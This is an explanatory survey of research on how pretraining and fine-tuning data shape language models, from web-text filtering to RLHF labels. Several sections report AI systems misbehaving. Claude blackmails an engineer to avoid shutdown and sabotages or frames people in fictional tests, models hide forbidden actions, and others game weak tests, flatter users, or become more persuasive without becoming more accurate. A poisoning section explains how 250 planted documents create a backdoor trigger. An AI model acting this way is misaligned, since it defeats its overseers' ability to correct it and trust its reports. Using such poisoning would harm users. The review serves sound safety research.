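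They also found that deduplication can lower a model's score. When they trained 7-billion-parameter models on an even sample from DCLM-Baseline, the models scored 44.4. When they removed near-copies before sampling, the score fell to 41.7. Pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average, so removing the copies first leaves fewer good pages in the sample. Training on the copies themselves was much worse, at 34.1. The best method they tried, which scored 46.1, kept one copy of each page that ranked highly on both the classifier's score and the number of copies.

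### The case against filtering

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether any filter would still beat raw text if compute were unlimited. They filtered a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl to make five versions. An English-language filter kept 28% of the text, a repetition filter 45%, a filter for common English words 50%, the RefinedWeb rules 13%, and the full DCLM-Baseline process 2.1%. They trained models of increasing size on each version, for increasing numbers of passes, and measured the average loss on three other text collections.

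With 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw text did worse than those trained on text from the four looser filters, and it showed no sign of catching up. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on raw text overtook those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, which could have put it at a disadvantage, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million and found that raw text still did better.

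Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk to the training data, using random strings of letters and real web pages with the words in random order. Small models got worse. Larger models did nearly as well with the random strings as without them, and the shuffled pages improved their performance. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better on a mix with twice as much shuffled text as normal text than on the normal text alone. Shuffled pages still keep related words near each other, such as "Paris" and "France" on a page about France. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, so that the two don't interfere.

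The compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens of raw text to do better than with RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both estimates of the compute needed were near 10^30 arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, which is 2,000 times less, so even by their estimates, filtering still helps at present.

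The projection stretches the data a long way, since 240 trillion tokens is 24,000 times the largest pool they tested. They also list several limits of their own:

- They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some, may be less stable on bad data.
- They did not vary the mixture or its order during training, and did no fine-tuning afterwards.
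- Their samples contain a smaller share of duplicates than the whole of Common Crawl.
- The text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated writing.
- Model-written training text could postpone the crossing point, or remove the advantage of raw text entirely.

False statements are a further exception because, unlike random letters, they contradict correct information. An example is a well-written page claiming that ibuprofen is safe with every blood-pressure tablet. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough such pages would teach a model the wrong answer. In a small check of four subjects, they found at least ten times as many Common Crawl pages supporting the correct answers to test questions as contradicting them. Their analysis shows that a filter improves a model's answer only if it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the right ones. A filter that judges style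 may not do that, because false pages can be as polished as true ones.

### How the results fit together

Fang and colleagues compared choices of text for a fixed amount of compute, while Mohri and colleagues increased compute on a fixed pool of text. With little compute, a model can train on only part of the available text, so bad pages take the place of good ones. Once there is enough compute to repeat the good pages many times, a bad page the model hasn't seen may teach it more than another repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found this reversal in models trained on images and captions. A filter that kept 10% of the data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute, when the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times.

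Mizrahi and colleagues, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), trained language models without repeating any text and still found that the best filter became looser as compute grew, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. The best choice went from keeping the top 3% of the text at 10^20 operations to keeping the top 30% at 10^23. If the trend continued, keeping everything would become best at around 10^25 or 10^26 operations, far fewer than Mohri and colleagues project. But Mizrahi and colleagues started from a collection that others had already cleaned, so keeping everything in it is much less extreme than training on unfiltered text. They also tested only four levels of filtering and warn that the trend may bend.

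The studies also measure different things. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on general text, whereas Fang and colleagues used task scores, and the work on classifier filters shows that one can improve while the other gets worse. Mohri and colleagues did find roughly the same pattern on three simple question-answering tests, though the results were noisy.

Developers may be able to label bad pages instead of deleting them or leaving them unmarked. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model grade documents on qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each one. A model trained on the labeled documents learns what both good and bad text look like, and users can ask it for good text. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters, labeling only the mathematics and code raised the average test score from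 43.1 to 48.7. The gains were smaller in fine-tuning, where the data was already clean.

### From small models to large ones

Training a full-sized model on every candidate dataset would be too expensive, so developers compare datasets by training small models on them. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets and found that results from models with 150 million parameters could be used to predict which of two datasets would be better for a model with a billion parameters. These predictions were correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in data usually affect small and large models in similar ways, even when their compute differs 175-fold, but that the effects can differ when the small model is much smaller still.

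*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 runs, found only modest agreement between small and large models under standard settings. Agreement improved when the small models were adjusted less at each training step. Small models also score close to chance on many tests, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), so their scores may not distinguish a good dataset from a bad one.

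A small test also makes strict filters look better than they are, because it can use fresh text throughout, while the full run has to repeat its best sources. Reflection AI shrinks the pool of text along with the run, so the number of passes stays the same. It tests each change on a series of models of increasing size and ignores differences in compute efficiency of less than 5%, because chance can produce them. Beam's final loss matched the prediction from the smaller models. This is good evidence that careful small runs can predict the loss of a larger model trained on the chosen data, but it doesn't show that the rejected datasets would have done worse at full size.

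The largest pretraining runs use roughly 50,000 times as much compute as the largest models in Ardalani and colleagues' experiments, and small errors grow when results are extrapolated that far. In the invented example, changing the raw set's exponent from 0.30 to 0.29 moves the crossing point from 1 trillion tokens to about 34 trillion, more than Beam's entire training run. Most of these experiments also stop at the base model, so they can't show how much a difference in pretraining data still matters after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Outsiders have little chance of checking this on the largest models, because developers now rarely release their filtering code or its results, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a review of 55 technical reports.

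## Experiments on how small amounts of data change behaviour

The web-text experiments changed most of a model's training data and mainly measured its ability. Much smaller changes can alter a model's behaviour, even on subjects that the new data doesn't cover. Researchers have made models behave worse by training them on flawed computer code, lists of numbers or 250 planted documents. They have also improved a model's behaviour by training it on a small set of conversations in which it gives good advice.

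### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general. This is called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers and users. The usual example is fine-tuning on insecure code, which is code with security holes. A model trained this way may give harmful advice or talk about seeking power, though neither appears in the code.

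Most explanations start from pretraining, in which a base model learns to continue text by villains, con artists and careful experts alike. Later training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant. Code with undisclosed security holes is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code can make the model write more like that character on other topics too. It might then lie about whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets.

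*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this account with a pattern in the model's internal activity, the "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Artificially strengthening the feature makes a model more misaligned, and weakening it makes the model less so. In training data that mixed correct and incorrect examples of code and health information, as little as 5% incorrect data made the feature more active. This result measures internal activity, not how often the model gave bad answers, but the paper suggests using the feature to flag suspicious training data.

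*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weakened those linked to safety and being an assistant. Adjusting a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

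*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. This could happen alongside a shift towards a darker character. The researchers asked models to play a range of characters and answer questionnaires, then compared the insecure-code version with the original model and with a control version trained on secure code. The internal activity of the insecure-code version varied in fewer independent ways.

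Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can harm its behaviour much more on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity on them before fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules, but none taught the narrow task equally well with less general harm.

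*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as one of the best current defences. Developers add an explanation to the training request, for instance that the user wants insecure code for a security exercise. The code stays the same, but a helpful assistant could now have written it, so training on it is less likely to worsen the model's character.

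### Subliminal learning

An expert could find the flaws in bad code, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data contains no visible sign of the trait it passes on. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed the same preference, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

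Statistical patterns in the numbers must transmit the trait, since the lists contain nothing else. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Other researchers later reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B.

Subliminal learning may depend on how the student model is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk is lower for developers who adjust the whole model. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation on the models that showed the effect most reliably.

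### Number or share of bad documents

Data poisoning means planting harmful documents in training data. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a certain trigger phrase. Until 2025 most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% of it would be an enormous amount to plant.

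Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main comparison. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

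Poisoning the training data with 250 documents created the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on that share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

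Clean text probably never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the planted association. This would explain why the result differs from the theory of wrong labels, where the share of errors matters because correct labels can offset wrong ones. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may counteract any dilution.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

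These experiments don't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial model. The largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the largest commercial models train on, and producing gibberish is easy to learn. In a separate test, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiments did not test whether backdoors survive realistic safety training, and earlier work on this is inconclusive.

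### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also leave documents out of pretraining so that a model never learns certain facts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are often enough to undo their safety training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered a model's training data to keep it ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A more precise version, used only in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier trained partly on expert-labeled examples to distinguish risky biology from ordinary biology. This second step reduced the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The two-step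 filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a harder version that scored each possible answer separately. On the harder version, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

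The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a model with a search tool could find much of what the filter had removed. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defenses resisted both fine-tuning and supplied passages at once.

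O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the model false biology, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false documents often raised the model's test scores. They suspect the documents made the model more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Adding examples of good behaviour to training data may improve a model's behaviour more than removing bad ones. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people, and a model that identifies itself as an AI might imitate them. Tice and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1%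 of the data. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They had written artificial documents to match some of the scenarios but not the others.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
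| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped far more than filtering, and also helped in scenarios they didn't match. Many of them describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, and training data without any text about AI contains no such examples. The added bad examples had no effect on scenarios they didn't match.

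The benefit of the good examples lasted through later training. After fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average ability scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after the later training, perhaps because it had learned more clearly what to avoid.

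Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, however. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same artificial documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model with good examples still did best and the one with bad examples worst, though the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the two models mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as a model with no added documents. In tests where the models carried out tasks, such as impossible coding problems that invite cheating, the three did not differ significantly.

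OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Its models also had no safety training, unlike Tice and colleagues', so the two experiments didn't test the same process. But OpenAI's tests are closer to what users do, and they are a good reason not to treat the drop from 45% to 9% as a forecast for commercial models.

### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude could use tools in these tests, but nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without them.

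The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed that instruction before training. Finally, they tried training on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice.

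| Added training data | Tokens | Bad actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, yet it needed only a twenty-eighth as many tokens as the larger set of refusals. It also did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Claude had revised each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, the rate of bad actions was much higher, at 19%.

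In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents resembled those of Tice and colleagues, but they described a whole character and its reasons, and many of the stories were about ordinary conversations.

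Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the team at the same company that studies Claude's internal workings. He reported that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

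Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support Lindsey's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mainly in experiments on older and smaller models, that the effects of training on carefully chosen data can carry over to new situations. Lindsey's view is a general judgment rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it draws on much newer models.

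Success may also depend on how well developers understand the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public tests, though, so it was already clear what the agents had to fix.

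### What a labeler can miss

Checking training examples one at a time would not have predicted most of these results. Every example in Kutasov and colleagues' first set of refusals and in their set with ethical reasoning was correct, so a labeler checking whether the assistant resisted temptation would have passed both sets. Yet training on the first set left the rate of bad actions at 15%, while training on the set with ethical reasoning left it at about 3%. Selecting refusals by their score from Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse than selecting them with an AI judge.

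Parts of a training example that seem irrelevant can affect what a model learns. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety conversations, left the user's request alone, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Claude then improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests, although a reviewer who read only the requests and answers would have seen no change in the data.

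A poisoned document that breaks into gibberish is easy to recognize but hard to find. If clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. By the rule of three, a team would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. In subliminal learning, reading all the training data wouldn't help, because every line is just numbers.

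Developers therefore also need to check what a dataset does to a model. They can train a small copy of the model on the dataset and test its behaviour on unrelated subjects, or look for internal warning signs such as the toxic persona feature. The behavioural tests can still miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

### From constructed experiments to ordinary training

Because the researchers chose the data and compared the results with control models, these experiments are good evidence that small amounts of data can cause large changes. They are much weaker evidence about how often such changes happen by accident. Ordinary datasets mix many influences, and later training can weaken or reverse an effect, as it did with Tice and colleagues' bad examples. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

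To test more ordinary data, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those most closely linked to the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content turned into artificial requests and answers did, in more than one model.

Web text contains many villains, so this is reassuring about pretraining, but less so about fine-tuning, where the data is normally requests paired with answers written by labelers or other models. Tice and colleagues cite later work that produced emergent misalignment in realistic post-training. A bad answer in a fine-tuning set may do more harm than the same content on a web page, because the model learns it as something the assistant would write.

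## Experiments that change the human feedback used in training

OpenAI showed with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, how much example answers and preference labels can improve a model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most of them spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test on recognising sensitive text, writing good replies to delicate requests, and ranking answers much as the researchers did. The labelers wrote example answers for fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model had roughly 200,000 or more to learn from. These comparisons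 overlapped heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as if each were a separate judgment, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Fine-tuning and feedback training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

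Fine-tuning on the example answers already helped a good deal, so preference labels explain only part of the gain. The kind of data also mattered. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, labelers preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that are easy for a program to grade, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

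### What developers use besides human comparisons

Many developers now replace some or all of the human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook from RLHF Book, says that new teams often use AI judges or ready-made reward models to avoid collecting preference data from scratch. It adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods. Outsiders therefore have few chances to study how the human labels used to train a real model affect it.

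Developers can also write grading criteria that list what a good answer needs, such as a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and have a person or an AI judge check each point. For mathematics and code, they can often rely on automatic checks instead. But simple rules can't capture complicated preferences, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, so reward models remain useful for much of what people ask.

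### Human labels against AI labels

Liu and colleagues, at the company Skywork AI, tested what human labels add when AI judges can label far more data. They report each reward model's average score, in points, on public tests. A typical test item pairs a request with a better and a worse answer, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher. A gain of two points means roughly that the reward model gets two more items in a hundred right. It doesn't measure how many fewer labels are wrong or how much a language model's answers have improved.

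Researchers started with a reward model that scored 71.0 and added public preference data to its training set. When AI judges alone filtered the new data, the score rose by only 0.1, which could be chance. When people filtered it, the score rose by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples with human labels raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labeling without those examples.

The labelers relied heavily on software to produce these labels. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, and they could consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves. To find out how much this help mattered, Liu and colleagues had the same labelers work under three conditions.

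| What the labelers had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Without help, people did barely better than the AI judges. Their gain of 0.4 points is smaller than some of the differences between the three batches of data, which reached 0.6 points in a preliminary check by Liu and colleagues. The experiment strongly supports giving labelers good tools, but it is weak evidence that unaided people label better than AI. Liu and colleagues also suspect that their AI judges were too weak, and the models available now are much stronger.

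The full process used human effort sparingly. Over eight rounds, the team found pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly and had AI judges label similar ones. They then used the resulting reward models to filter tens of millions more pairs without further human work. Their best reward model trained on the remaining 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. *RLTHF* (2025) also combines human and AI labelers. An AI model labels everything, a reward model helps find the labels most likely to be wrong, and people correct those.

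### Wrong labels in real preference data

Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs of public preference data did not improve their reward model. If the labeling errors were purely random, the extra data would have made up for them. AI models had labeled much of this data, so one likely explanation is that many of the labels share the same mistakes.

The team reversed the labels on pairs from the 14 million that the filters had rejected. Adding these reversed pairs raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a batch of labels should help only if more than half of them are wrong, so most of the labels the team reversed were probably wrong, at least by the standard of these tests.

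Labelers may not notice when their recorded choice has been reversed. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the recorded preferences of people and AI judges, and both often accepted choices they had never made. Asking labelers to confirm their earlier choices could therefore give a developer false reassurance. Standard measures of reward-model quality also did not detect the damage from training on swapped labels.

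### Screened labelers, unscreened labelers and users

The InstructGPT project included a limited comparison of screened and unscreened labelers. OpenAI hired a second group from the same firms without giving them the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often (77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6%). Ouyang and colleagues also split the screened labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the remaining group's choices, slightly below the 72.4% for labelers in the training groups.

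The labelers' preferences were evidently not just personal quirks, but agreement doesn't show that the labelers were right. OpenAI also used the unscreened group's labels only to judge finished models, not to train one, so the comparison doesn't show whether screening, let alone expertise, produces better training data.

Users know better than any hired labeler what they wanted from an answer, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify the careful ones. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one of which is generally better. If careful people prefer the better model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

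1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A user with η = 1 always chooses carefully, and one with η = 0 picks at random. This is equivalent to the earlier formula for flipped labels, with η = 1 − 2e. If μ is 0.7, careful users choose the better model 70% of the time and random users 50%, so about 40 votes from each user are enough to separate the two types fairly well.

The developer has to estimate μ separately, for example from a few dozen expert labels, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6 or mostly guessing if μ is 1. Cai and Li report that filtering users this way improved later training. But the filter measures only whether a user favours the generally preferred model, so if that model also flatters more, a user who always votes for flattery will look very attentive.

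### How preferences teach the wrong lesson

A preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into a single number, which also reflects the labeler's culture and the design of the labeling screen. Training then strongly optimizes the language model to increase that number.

OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the model developed a fairly harmless flaw: it hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction partly caused the hedging.

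Reward models can also favor polished answers over correct ones. RM-Bench, one of the tests Liu and colleagues used, pairs correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. An earlier Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters chose the correct answer 88.9% of the time when it was the more polished one, but only 42.1% of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong answer was more polished. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% when the wrong answer was more polished, so better preference data can remove much of this bias.

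Sycophancy is more dangerous because users are least likely to notice an error they already believe. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. A woman who is sure that ibuprofen is safe to take with her medication may well choose the reply that agrees with her, and a model trained on such choices will learn to agree. OpenAI later released an update to GPT-4o without realising that it was sycophantic.

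Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that Sharma and colleagues' studies with human judges used a prompt that told the model to deceive people. The studies therefore showed that false answers can persuade people, but not that ordinary training makes a model produce them.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues trained models with what they called a standard RLHF process, then measured how often people approved the models' wrong answers.

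For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in that time. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

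For the reading experiment, the team used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers. For the programming experiment, the team used no reward model and instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

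| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Did the critics rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | No |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | Yes, but without people |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | No |

Wen and colleagues emphasise increases of 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. The models' accuracy barely changed.

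Comments from the evaluators suggest how this happened. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code with few helper functions. The students struggled to follow this code, so they relied on simple tests, which it passed. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

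Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The critics' repair

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after trying to build on the code. They report that the training software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the questions. The model in training therefore usually had no way to work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was not given the story at all, had no way to recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models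 gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model could see which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

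Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran another test that cut text from the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, which was the original sign that the model was exploiting the reward. In their summary, they attribute this exploitation entirely to the missing text, but the test result means that the change of model or prompts must have mattered too.

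They did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found similar problems in it. The software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

### Wen's reply and what survives

In a reply published with the original critique, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately built the flaws into the rewards to imitate poor supervision, and had never rewarded or requested deception. They said they had kept the story from the reward model because real labelers don't have time to check a long article. They also said that training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories can.

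The reply is a reasonable defence of studying bad supervision, but it doesn't show that the original paper tested standard practice. The paper presented its rewards as widely accepted, and most readers would not have guessed that the model rarely had enough text to answer. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentioned these choices, which isn't quite right. A table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the story, though the table is easy to miss.

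Developers can overlook such faults, as Anthropic did with its login tasks that supplied no password, although Chandna and colleagues argue that a competent developer would fix them before training. A model that can't succeed honestly may well learn to look successful, and this can happen by accident in a real training run.

Nobody has shown an error in the human measurements, which found that people with access to the story approved more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading results therefore show that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its reward depends on arguments that the reward model can't check. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, or how large the effect is. The specialised reward model, which produced the 24.1-point increase, also lacked the story, so its result has the same weakness as the one Chandna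 and colleagues reran.

The programming result is somewhat more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the reward came from a weak automatic check that the researchers designed to resemble human judgment, so the result is evidence about what happens when a reward covers only the easiest tests, not about models trained on preference labels.

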